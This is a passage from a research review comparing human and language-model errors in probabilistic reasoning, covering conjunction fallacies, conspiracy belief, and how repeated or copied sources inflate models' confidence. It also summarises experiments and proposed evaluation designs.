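Economists have measured double counting in experiments that use only numbers. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann paid participants to estimate an unknown number from several noisy signals. In one condition, participants saw the first signal and three messages, each of which averaged the first signal with a different new one. They knew how the messages were made and could calculate the other three signals.

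Suppose the first signal is 200 and the other three are 100. The participant sees 200, 150, 150 and 150. Averaging these numbers gives 162.5, while the average of the original signals is 125. This method gives the first signal five eighths of the weight instead of the correct quarter. Many participants made this mistake, though others came close to the right answer.

Enke and Zimmermann found that most participants could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing the dependence between reports and thinking it through. People can thus know exactly how reports are related and still fail to use that knowledge. The error shrank when the researchers simplified the task or drew attention to the underlying signals.

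In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) used a task closer to ordinary news reading. Participants read articles that agreed on a conclusion and drew either on different primary sources or all on the same one. They were equally confident in the conclusion in both conditions, even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable. People may therefore endorse a rule without applying it to their next judgement.

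In later experiments, people did better under some conditions. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, suspected that the earlier participants had been unsure whether the different primary sources were independent, since two experts in separate articles might rely on the same data. When the materials left this unclear, the illusion appeared again. When the researchers emphasised that the sources had separate data, and compared confidence with a no-consensus baseline, participants gave more weight to the independent sources. Equal confidence is therefore not always a mistake, because a reader who suspects that all the sources are related has little reason to prefer one set. A good test has to make it equally clear which sources are independent and which are related.

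### Conspiracy believers and conjunctions

All these errors occur in people with no particular interest in conspiracy theories. A few studies have tested whether conspiracy believers make more of them, most using conjunction problems. *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy* (Brotherton and French, 2014) reports two of these studies.

In the first, 91 members of the public in London, aged 18 to 73, judged well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claims that MI6 killed Princess Diana and that the moon landings were fake. They rated how much they agreed with each theory and how plausible, convincing, worth considering, interesting and coherent they found it. Brotherton and French averaged all six ratings over 16 theories into a score from 1 to 7. A separate scale of 18 statements measured belief in the paranormal.

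The participants then read 24 short scenarios and gave the "chances in 100" of two events and of both together. Eight scenarios were neutral, with events such as a warm day and people sitting in a pub's beer garden. In eight others, the two events together suggested something paranormal, such as a dream about a fire and a real fire at a sister's house. The last eight hinted at a conspiracy. In one, Patrick discovers that his employer's drug raises the risk of heart disease. The two events are that a computer failure destroys his data and that he is taken off the project. Neither event proves a cover-up, but together they suggest one. Participants made an error when they rated both events together as more likely than at least one of the two events.

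The participants made 8.2 errors on average, and 93 per cent made at least one. People with higher conspiracy scores made more errors, with a correlation of 0.37 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation didn't differ significantly between neutral (0.36), paranormal (0.24) and conspiracy (0.36) scenarios. When Brotherton and French split the sample at the median conspiracy score, the upper half averaged 9.7 errors and the lower half 6.6. The split explained about 10 per cent of the variance left unexplained by the other factors in the analysis (a partial eta squared of 0.10). Paranormal belief correlated more weakly with errors (0.20), and the correlation fell just short of statistical significance, although a median split gave a significant difference (9.5 errors against 6.7).

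The second study tested 95 first-year psychology students, 76 of them women, on the neutral and conspiracy scenarios only. It measured conspiracy belief with general statements, such as the claim that governments carry out terrorist acts on their own soil and disguise their involvement. Conspiracy belief correlated with total errors at 0.29 (0.21 for neutral scenarios and 0.30 for conspiracy ones). The half of the students with higher belief scores averaged 8.6 errors out of 16, and the other half averaged 6.8 (partial eta squared 0.06).

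These correlations are modest. At 0.37, conspiracy scores and errors share about 14 per cent of their variance, and at 0.29 they share about 8 per cent. The label "believers" for the upper half also overstates the difference between the two halves. In the London sample, the upper half averaged 3.6 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so the study mostly compared firm sceptics with milder ones.

In *Statistical Bias and Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories*, Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues tested 246 people, mostly students, on conjunction problems and on their understanding of randomness. One question about randomness asked which sequence of coin tosses was most likely when all were equally likely. People who made more conjunction errors tended to believe more in conspiracy theories. As in the London study, the setting of the conjunction problems made little difference to this link. Misjudging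 randomness was the strongest predictor of paranormal belief. These results suggest a general habit of reasoning. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found that adults who made more conjunction errors about games of chance also made more about people's characters, which would also fit such a habit.

But when Wabnegger, Gremsl and Schienle gave 500 participants scenarios about coronavirus conspiracies, miraculous healings and ordinary events, belief in conspiracy theories was associated with errors only in the coronavirus scenarios, and religiosity only with errors about healings. Their sample was more than twice the size of Brotherton and French's two combined, so a shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the lack of a link in the ordinary scenarios, though differences in the scenarios and belief measures might. The results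 suggest that people err where a story fits what they already believe, and that believers may reason about ordinary events as well as anyone else.

None of these designs can show that conjunction errors lead people to conspiracy theories. Believing in hidden plots could instead make someone see connections everywhere, or each could reinforce the other, as Brotherton and French suggest. According to PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction fallacy* (2021), Wabnegger and colleagues recommended following people over time.

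A third factor, such as careless answering, could also produce both the errors and the high conspiracy scores. Someone who rated the London scenarios at random would make an error in about two thirds of them, or 16 out of 24. Random answers on the conspiracy scale would average about 4, well above the sample's median of 3. A few people answering this way could create part of the correlation. The student study is less exposed to this problem because random answers on its scale would average 3, the same as its median.

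### Whether conspiracy believers value coherence

The comparison between research agents and conspiracy believers relies on the assumption that believers are drawn to accounts that fit together. *Dead and Alive*, a well-known study by Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton (2012), seemed to show the opposite. The more participants believed Princess Diana had faked her death, the more they believed she had been murdered. Participants who thought Osama bin Laden was already dead before the American raid on his compound were also more inclined to think he was still alive. Wood and colleagues argued that people can believe conspiracy theories that contradict each other as long as each fits a broader belief that the authorities are hiding something. In their second study, belief in a cover-up accounted for the link between the two bin Laden theories.

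However, a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. If half of a sample answers "strongly disagree" to both and the other half answers "disagree" to both, the correlation is perfect even though everyone rejects both. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, with four studies and more than 7,000 participants. They found the familiar positive correlations, but these came largely from people who disbelieved both theories.

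In Brotherton and French's London data, only 4.4 per cent of participants, or about four people, scored above the midpoint for the theory that Diana faked her death. So any correlation with that item mostly reflects how firmly people rejected it.

The 2023 findings remove the best-known evidence that believers tolerate direct contradictions. They don't show that believers value coherence more than other people do, since a person can avoid contradictions without preferring a story that connects everything. Brotherton and French asked participants how coherent they found each theory, but combined the answers with ratings of agreement and plausibility, so the scores can't be used to tell whether coherence attracted anyone to a theory. Gagliardi (2023) reviewed the wider research on cognitive biases in conspiracy belief and raised possible weaknesses of the approach.

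### Comparisons that researchers can test on machines

The experiments that changed the evidence or its presentation transfer best to models, because a researcher can make the same change and measure the same outcome. For conjunctions, the most useful design presents the short claim and the detailed one in separate conversations, as with the forecasters. The two versions of the heart-attack question serve as a control by showing how much of the error disappears when the details no longer explain each other. The scenarios must be new, because a model may have learned the answer to the Linda problem from its training text.

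Pennington and Hastie's design needs only a fixed set of evidence presented in two orders. Enke and Zimmermann's task on repeated testimony has an exact right answer, so it can measure the size of a model's error as well as its direction. The later work on consensus also varies how clear it is from the text which sources are independent. A model that discounts copies only when the relationship is explicit in the text would have much the same weakness as many of the human participants.

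The correlations with conspiracy belief are much harder to apply to research agents, because they describe differences between people, and a model has no obvious equivalent of a person's score on a conspiracy scale. Those differences are also small compared with the number of errors nearly everyone makes. The London participants with below-median conspiracy scores still averaged more than six errors each. Research agents are therefore better compared with people in general than with conspiracy believers.

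## Conjunction tests on language models

Early chatbots readily made conjunction errors. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in the corner of a café, and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or "an artist who likes to read". GPT-3.5, the model then used in ChatGPT, chose the longer description in 18 of 20 separate conversations, while 10 of 20 people did. When the researchers asked it why, it went through the details and said they fitted an artist who likes to read.

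Suri and colleagues had planned to use the Linda problem, which ChatGPT got wrong in their early trials. Suri described the error in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT gave the right answer. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had corrected the answer through training on human feedback. They then wrote the café problem as a replacement, and ChatGPT failed it, so it had apparently learned the answer to the Linda problem without learning the conjunction rule.

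### Recognising the puzzle

A model can solve a famous problem by applying the rule or by recognising the problem from its training text. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tried to separate the two by changing words that don't affect the logic. They gave nine models 500 conjunction problems, each preceded by a worked example. The example was the Linda problem in one version of the test and the same problem about someone called Bob in the other. Every model did worse after the Bob example, so some of the models' success must have depended on recognising Linda.

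Details that fitted the story misled these models, as they mislead people. One problem described Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The options were that he is a law enforcement worker, or that he is a law enforcement worker and participates in cultural preservation organisations. In 400 problems of this type, the models generally did better when Jiang and colleagues replaced the fitting detail with an unrelated one, although Kai's replacement detail, learning the ukulele, still partly fitted his description. Accuracy also rose when they replaced a celebrity's name with an unknown one, for example Taylor Swift with Lauren.

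These models are now old, but the method is still useful. If a model does well on a classic problem but badly on a logically identical one, its score on the classic problem is weak evidence of how it will handle a new story.

### Error rates in newer models

Newer models make fewer conjunction errors. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had made 78 estimates, such as the probability that Donald Trump would win Ohio, or that he would win both Ohio and Missouri. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each participant, telling it to answer as someone of that person's age, gender, education and home state. It couldn't search the web and could see only its last seven answers.

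Imannezhad and colleagues counted two kinds of conjunction fallacy. People commit a *single* fallacy when they rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, and a *double* fallacy when they rate it as more likely than both. If someone gives Trump a 60 per cent chance of winning Ohio and a 90 per cent chance of winning Missouri, giving him 70 per cent for winning both is a single fallacy, and giving him 95 per cent is a double fallacy. The usual mistake about Linda is a single fallacy, since people rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" but below "feminist".

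People committed a fallacy in 58.5 per cent of their conjunction judgements, and 37 per cent of those fallacies were double. GPT-5 committed one in 18.8 per cent, and only 0.5 per cent of those were double; the rest were the kind seen in the Linda problem. GPT-5 presumably knew who had won the 2020 election, so the researchers repeated the test with unnamed candidates in the 2028 election. The error rate fell to 12.9 per cent, which makes it unlikely that knowing the result had kept the first rate low.

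The gap between GPT-5 and people partly reflects how carelessly some people answered. Participants' error rate was not far below the two thirds that random answers would produce. Their probabilities for Trump and Joe Biden winning the same state should have summed to 100 per cent but were off by 25 points on average. GPT-5's sums were almost exactly right, partly because the six single-state questions came first and it could see its earlier answers while working through them.

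GPT-5 runs that overrated "A and B" also underrated "A or B", with a correlation of 0.97 between the two errors, compared with 0.03 among people. This suggests that GPT-5's two errors have a single cause, while people make them for separate reasons. However, Imannezhad and colleagues warn that GPT-5's low error rates could have produced the high correlation.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) reported still lower error rates for five models on 50 conjunction items in English. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 erred 5 per cent of the time, and Mistral Large 10 per cent. The test may be smaller than 50 items suggests, because 5 per cent of 50 is not a whole number and another table in the paper lists the items as ten sets. Haiku's rate could therefore come from a single failure.

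The same five models did much worse when they had to respond to changing evidence. Cho and Koshiyama gave them scenarios in which the evidence for an outcome became stronger or weaker in steps, so the probability should have moved steadily in one direction. In English, the models moved the probability the wrong way in 28 to 33 per cent of the steps. Some of these reversals may be noise, since a model asked the same question twice often gives slightly different numbers. A research agent's task is much closer to this test than to the Linda problem, because the agent's evidence also arrives a piece at a time.

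Models that make few conjunction errors can also be incoherent in other ways. Cho and Koshiyama asked models for the probability that, for example, a student would pass an exam, and separately for the probability that the student would fail. GPT-5.4's two answers summed to 110 per cent on average. Those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had made no conjunction errors in English, summed to about 92 per cent. When the scenario stated the probability outright, so that the models did not have to estimate it, the sums were exactly 100 per cent.

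A single sentence of context could also change a model's estimate a lot. In one scenario, a start-up had either kept several customers through multiple contracts (the favourable version) or had expenses rising almost as fast as its revenue (the unfavourable version). Across the scenarios, the average gap between estimates for the favourable and unfavourable versions was 20.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. These sentences are real evidence, so the estimates should move somewhat, but the scenarios have no correct answers for judging whether they moved too far.

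### One rule in two wordings

The starkest result comes from Jev, a model made by TypeSafe AI. Jev reads a situation and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option, rather than writing text as a chatbot would, so that other software can act on its output. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking.

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev two conjunction problems, one from the original research and one that they had edited. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. It gave the right answer a probability of about 90 per cent on the original problem and less than 3 per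 cent on the edited one. The paper doesn't print the wording of either problem, so readers can't judge from it which change caused the reversal.

Five hundred answers to one question show that Jev answers it consistently, but they don't show how Jev handles other questions. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore wrote 30 more scenarios, varying the subject, the wording, the language and how plausible the added detail was. Jev was wrong in 54 per cent of 15,000 responses, slightly worse than chance. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. In two others, swapping the order of the options changed its answers from always wrong to always right.

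Jev seems to have recognised a famous problem, though Imperatrice and colleagues note that their results don't establish that Jev memorised it. The edited problem may have been harder for some other reason. Still, models that write out their reasoning have shown a similar weakness on other puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

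One puzzle is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each can meet a yellow one, and all of them end up maroon. Models including OpenAI's o1 and o3 did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easier versions, often because they reused steps from the harder solution. They did better when Malek and colleagues retold the easy puzzle as a story about football fans, without the familiar wording that had kept them from following the simpler logic.

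Neither result gives an error rate for research agents. Malek and colleagues didn't test conjunctions, and Jev writes no text, so it can't work through the rule in writing before answering. But a developer might well use a model like Jev inside an agent to decide quickly whether to accept a claim, and a high score on textbook problems would be poor evidence that it does this reliably.

### Whether a model's probabilities fit together

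The conjunction rule is only one of the constraints on a set of probabilities. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that forecast real events obey ten of them. They scored violations by the profit a gambler could guarantee from them. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, a gambler can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays one dollar if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most one dollar.

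Two of the checks apply directly to stories. One requires the probability of "P and Q" to be no higher than that of either part, and no lower than the probabilities of the two parts allow. The other requires the probability of a chain of three claims to equal the probability of the first, times that of the second if the first is true, times that of the third if the first two are true. A violation counted as a failure only if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50 per cent chance and its opposite 60 per cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the two-claim check on about 24 per cent of question sets. It failed the three-claim check on 30 per cent of sets drawn from forecasting websites and 54 per cent of sets drawn from news articles.

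The o1-mini results are two years old, and Paleka and colleagues did not test forecasters that search for information, which they left to later work. Their more lasting finding is that more consistent models also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation as high as 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities. But adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one check didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on the other checks. They point out that a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes several of the checks.

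*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) found that Jev had trouble here too. The paper used 160 items with three possible answers each, such as whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open. When Jev was asked about each answer separately, its three probabilities summed to 114 per cent on average. A model with this tendency would be risky to use for judging explanations. If it considered only Aldmere's new sensors, and not the replaced main or the closed factory, it would tend to give the sensors too much credit. Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model tested on the same items, did not share this tendency, although its probabilities for a statement and its negation were less consistent than Jev's.

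Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a constraint that matters whenever a conclusion depends on something uncertain, such as whether a source is careful. The law of total probability requires the probability of a claim to equal its average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each possibility is:

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X given Z) + P(not Z) × P(X given not Z)

In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Given their track records, there is a 25.8 per cent chance that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4 per cent chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4 per cent chance if it is careless. The overall probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7 per cent.

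Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. He then compared the model's direct answer with the figure implied by its other answers. The *residual* is the difference between the two in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p):

residual = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the implied answer

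If a model said directly that the plant had a 40 per cent chance of closing, while its other answers implied 30.7 per cent, the residual would be −0.41 − (−0.81), or about 0.4. A residual of zero means that the answers agree, though they may all be wrong. The research organisation LawZero wants to train AI systems to have this kind of agreement, and Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models already have it.

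The table gives the average size of the residual, ignoring its sign. The last two columns cover items that describe the evidence only in words such as "usually". In the diagnosis items, the model infers which of three faults a machine has. In the multi-part items, sources of varying reliability report on the two to five parts of a claim, which is true only if every part is true.

| Model | All items | Diagnosis, in words | Multi-part claim, in words |
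|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.80 |

The two most coherent models gave direct answers that differed from the implied ones by less than two percentage points on average. Every model did worse on multi-part claims than on diagnoses. Haiku's average residual on the multi-part claims was 0.8, which is the difference between answering 60 per cent directly and implying 40 per cent through the parts. Every model was close to perfect when the items gave all the numbers and involved only a single claim or diagnosis, so the errors were not due to arithmetic.

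Potash found no shared tendency among models to give direct answers that were too high on multi-part claims, as would be expected if they generally found a complete story more convincing than its parts. Haiku's and DeepSeek's answers tended to be too high on some of these items, while Gemini's clearly tended to be too low. The parts were also independent facts about invented people and companies, not causes and effects, so these results are only weak evidence about how models treat an explanation that reads well.

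Longer reasoning didn't make answers more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek wrote nearly 17,000 and was less coherent than either. A model's answers were also no more coherent when a different wording of the same question led it to reason for longer. For every model, the figure implied by the parts of an answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half of cases. Direct answers with large residuals had errors two to five times as large as those with small residuals, so a large residual did serve as a warning.

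### From a short puzzle to a long report

A model could pass every conjunction test and still be far too confident in a long account, because the conjunction rule sets only an upper limit on the account's probability. Suppose a report makes ten claims, each 95 per cent likely if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. A model that starts at 95 per cent and subtracts one point for each further claim obeys the rule at every step but ends at 86 per cent.

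A conjunction puzzle also puts the short and long claims side by side and adds the extra detail with "and". An agent writing a report links claims with phrases such as "which led it to", so it would have to notice for itself that its account contains several claims, work out which depend on which, and remember how well its sources supported each one.

A research agent chooses the claims in its account, whereas in a conjunction experiment the researcher writes them. The agent looks for details that complete its explanation and leaves out those that don't fit, so its finished account will seem more coherent than the evidence it came from. If someone later asks the same model to rate the account, the model will be judging from the selected evidence, and its probabilities could be too high even if they are perfectly consistent with one another.

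None of these studies tests whether a research agent lowers its confidence when the conclusion of its own report depends on a chain of claims. Potash's multi-part items come closest, but he supplied the claims and the evidence, and the models did no searching. Paleka and colleagues used a three-claim check with the right arithmetic, but applied it to separate forecasting questions.

Researchers could combine the two methods. They would let an agent research a question whose answer they know, then split its main explanation into separate claims. In fresh conversations that include the agent's notes, they would ask for the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones are true, and for the probability of the whole explanation. Multiplying the claim probabilities and comparing the product with the direct estimate would show whether the agent rates the explanation as more probable than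 its claims justify. Comparing both with the truth over many reports would show whether the agent overrated the individual claims, which a coherence test alone would miss.

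## Experiments that repeat one source to a model

Double counting is easier to measure than overconfidence in a story. A verbatim copy adds no evidence, so a model that combines its sources correctly should be no more confident after reading a report three times than after reading it once. Researchers can therefore give a model the same document several times and measure how much its answer changes.

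### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, ran such an experiment with disputed questions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Naphade searched Google for a statement of each side, kept the most relevant paragraph from each page, and dropped any question that lacked a document on one side. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question.

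Each model first answered without any documents, then read up to ten that all opposed its answer. In one condition these were distinct web documents, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. The *flip rate* is the percentage of questions on which the model switched its answer between yes and no. The *flip threshold* is the average number of documents it took to switch the answer, counting only the questions where it switched. Naphade calculated both from a set of 200 questions.

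| Model | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrases | Threshold, distinct | Threshold, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did in every model, but it took more paraphrases, on average, to change an answer. Suppose, for example, that distinct documents change 60 answers out of 100, all at the first document, while paraphrases change 50 at the first document and another 20 at the fourth. The paraphrases then have a higher flip rate (70 per cent against 60) and a higher threshold, which is the average number of documents it takes to change an answer (1.9 against 1). Llama roughly followed this pattern. Distinct documents changed more of its answers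 when it had read only one or two, and paraphrases changed more when it had read a longer series.

Double counting alone can't explain why paraphrases did better. A model that mistook ten paraphrases for ten independent documents would give both sets about the same weight. Writing quality may explain the difference, since the paraphrases were clean prose from a language model and the distinct documents were raw web text. One document that Naphade prints as example evidence is a bibliography entry. The questions also have no agreed answers, so a switch isn't necessarily a mistake.

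Repetition mattered less when the model had already read one document on each side. Llama then gave more weight to distinct documents than to paraphrases, although some smaller models still sometimes favoured the paraphrases. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their probabilities, but the request came after they had answered, so they may have just been justifying their earlier answers.

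Llama was also poor at identifying which document had most influenced its answer. Naphade asked it which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. Its choice was correct for 26 per cent of 200 questions, so a user who asks a model which source influenced it most may well get the wrong answer.

The number of records presented to a model affects how much weight it gives the evidence, even when the words stay the same. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same four passages from one document, either as a single record or as four records. Splitting the passages raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four different sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. An agent that files several notes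 from one long page could give the page extra weight in the same way.

However, repetition doesn't seem to help models find the right answer. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small models about invented facts that no document disputed. Extra copies or paraphrases of a document did not significantly increase the number of correct answers, while documents from different genres, such as news reports and blogs, increased the number by 17 to 47 per cent. Together with GroupQA, this suggests that repetition can make a model more likely to accept a claim without making the claim easier to find.

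### How much of the news is copied

How much double counting matters depends on how often agents encounter copies. Metales and colleagues based their figure of 18.9 per cent of news articles on English articles published from 2017 to 2019. They looked for pairs at different outlets that shared at least 60 per cent of their five-word sequences. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the full collection and many articles' copies were outside it. The copies formed 12,243 groups of linked articles. Most groups involved only two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten.

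The researchers then classified 150 of the matching pairs:

| Relation between the two articles | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Syndicated material, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

The false matches shared only standard text, such as a login page. Filtering out this text removed nearly all of these matches and left the overall figure at 18.9 per cent. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed in every case on whether one article depended on the other.

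### One report and three reprints

To test whether models treat such copies as confirmation, Metales and colleagues wrote claims about invented people, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima". Each report of a claim was a single sentence under the name of an invented outlet. Four models judged whether each claim was true. Two were small models the researchers ran themselves, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and phi4 with 14 billion. The other two were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

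The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each judge accepted. Without a report, no judge accepted more than about 1 per cent.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Five copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 55 | 44 | 34 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 78 | 50 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 86 | 85 | 100 |

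Three reprints had a large effect on the two small judges. Llama 3.2 changed its verdict from false to true on 52 of the 80 claims and from true to false on none. Gemini Flash already judged nearly every claim true after one report, so that share could barely rise. The share of claims Gemini Pro judged true rose from 64 to 76 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The effect remained when the judges could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, so the forced choice did not cause it. Phi4 answered "unsure" for 68 per cent of claims after one report but only 4 per cent after three copies of it. It accepted nearly all the rest. Gemini Pro accepted 11 per cent of claims after one report and 59 per cent after three copies.

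The small judges accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, which wouldn't happen if they simply counted copies. The longer prompt might have confused them, so the researchers also mixed three copies with seven reports about other people. Llama's acceptance fell to 40 per cent in that test too, so length may explain its drop, but phi4's stayed at 93 per cent. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies were cut off before a verdict and counted as rejections. Excluding them raises its acceptance only from 50 to 61 per cent, so most of its drop remains unexplained.

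Repeated identical text may begin to look suspicious, since rival news organisations are unlikely to write the same sentence by chance. When Reuters, AP and BBC News replaced the invented outlets, the share of claims accepted after three copies fell from 90 to 55 per cent for phi4 and from 76 to 50 per cent for Gemini Pro.

The judges also differed in what they treated as a sign of separate sources. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, so it required different outlet names. Given the same copies, phi4 still accepted 62 per cent of the claims, which suggests that it responded to both the names and the repetition. Gemini Pro responded most to wording and accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Varied wording is a reasonable clue that reporters worked separately, but Aldmere's four rewrites of one press release would also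 have passed this test.

### Telling the judge that the reports share a source

In another condition, a note told the judges that the reports were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A judge that used the note correctly would accept three reprints about as often as one report. None of them did so:

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
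| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

The note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. They resembled the readers in the experiments on the illusion of consensus, who were as confident with one primary source as with several. Gemini Pro made the opposite error. Its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64 per cent when it learned that the three reports were really one, but it rejected every claim, including true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story. When "unsure" was an option, it chose that every time, which is much more sensible.

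Adding a false note that the copies were independent did not raise Gemini Pro's acceptance rate. But adding a note that three different wordings were rewrites of one story lowered it from 100 to 36 per cent. This asymmetry helps prevent the model from accepting false stories, though someone could also exploit it to discredit a well-supported story by labelling the reports as copies.

The effect also depended on how the information was presented. A table that listed the same original story beside each outlet, with no instruction about how to use it, cut Llama's acceptance from 71 to 42 per cent and Gemini Flash's from 100 to 49. Neither the table nor the note affected Phi4's acceptance.

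### Repetition against a trusted source

Repetition can also outweigh a model's preference for a more credible source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of records about invented people, places and organisations. The records in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between them. Naming the sources shifted the models' choices, and 11 of the 13 preferred records from government agencies or newspapers to records from private individuals or social media users.

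The researchers then set one government record against a contradictory claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways. When two users each supplied the same social media record, every model favored it over the government record, and the average preference shifted by 34 percentage points. When one user's record appeared twice, every model again favored social media, with an average shift of 30 points. When a single record named both users as its sources, the average shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government record.

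Repeating the text therefore caused most of the effect, and naming a second person added little. If the two users really had separate knowledge, the models gave too little weight to the second user as an independent source, as well as too much weight to the repeated text.

Both studies tested Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, with seemingly opposite results. Three copies from one outlet had no effect on its judgement in the experiment by Metales and colleagues, but it favoured the claim that one user repeated in the study by Schuster and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. A model judging a single claim can reject it, whereas a model that has to choose between two records may use repetition to break the tie. Schuster and colleagues also added the option "Can't be answered", but most models seldom chose it, even when the records named no sources and nothing favoured either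 one.

Telling the models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers whether or not a record was repeated, and also told it to consider its sources' credibility. In a test where a government record conflicted with repeated claims from no named source, this cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent while keeping 72.5 per cent of the original preference for the government. The training used newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of sources, but the researchers don't know whether it would extend to ordinary web pages.

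### Showing the judge one report per chain

If a judge can't discount copies, software can remove them before the judge sees the evidence. Metales and colleagues tested this for a model that keeps learning from the news, with a judge deciding which claims the model may learn. In a simulation, each lie appeared in one original report and ten copies. A detector grouped the copies it recognised into chains, and the judge saw only the earliest report from each chain.

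The filter reduced the share of copied lies that the judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. It also reduced the share of true claims they accepted, by an average of no more than 4.2 points. It helped Gemini Flash least, because that model accepts claims from a single report even without copies.

Phi4 still accepted 33 per cent of the copied lies, down from 57 per cent. The detector catches 92 per cent of lightly edited copies, but missing one is enough to make a lie appear to have two sources. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 per cent.

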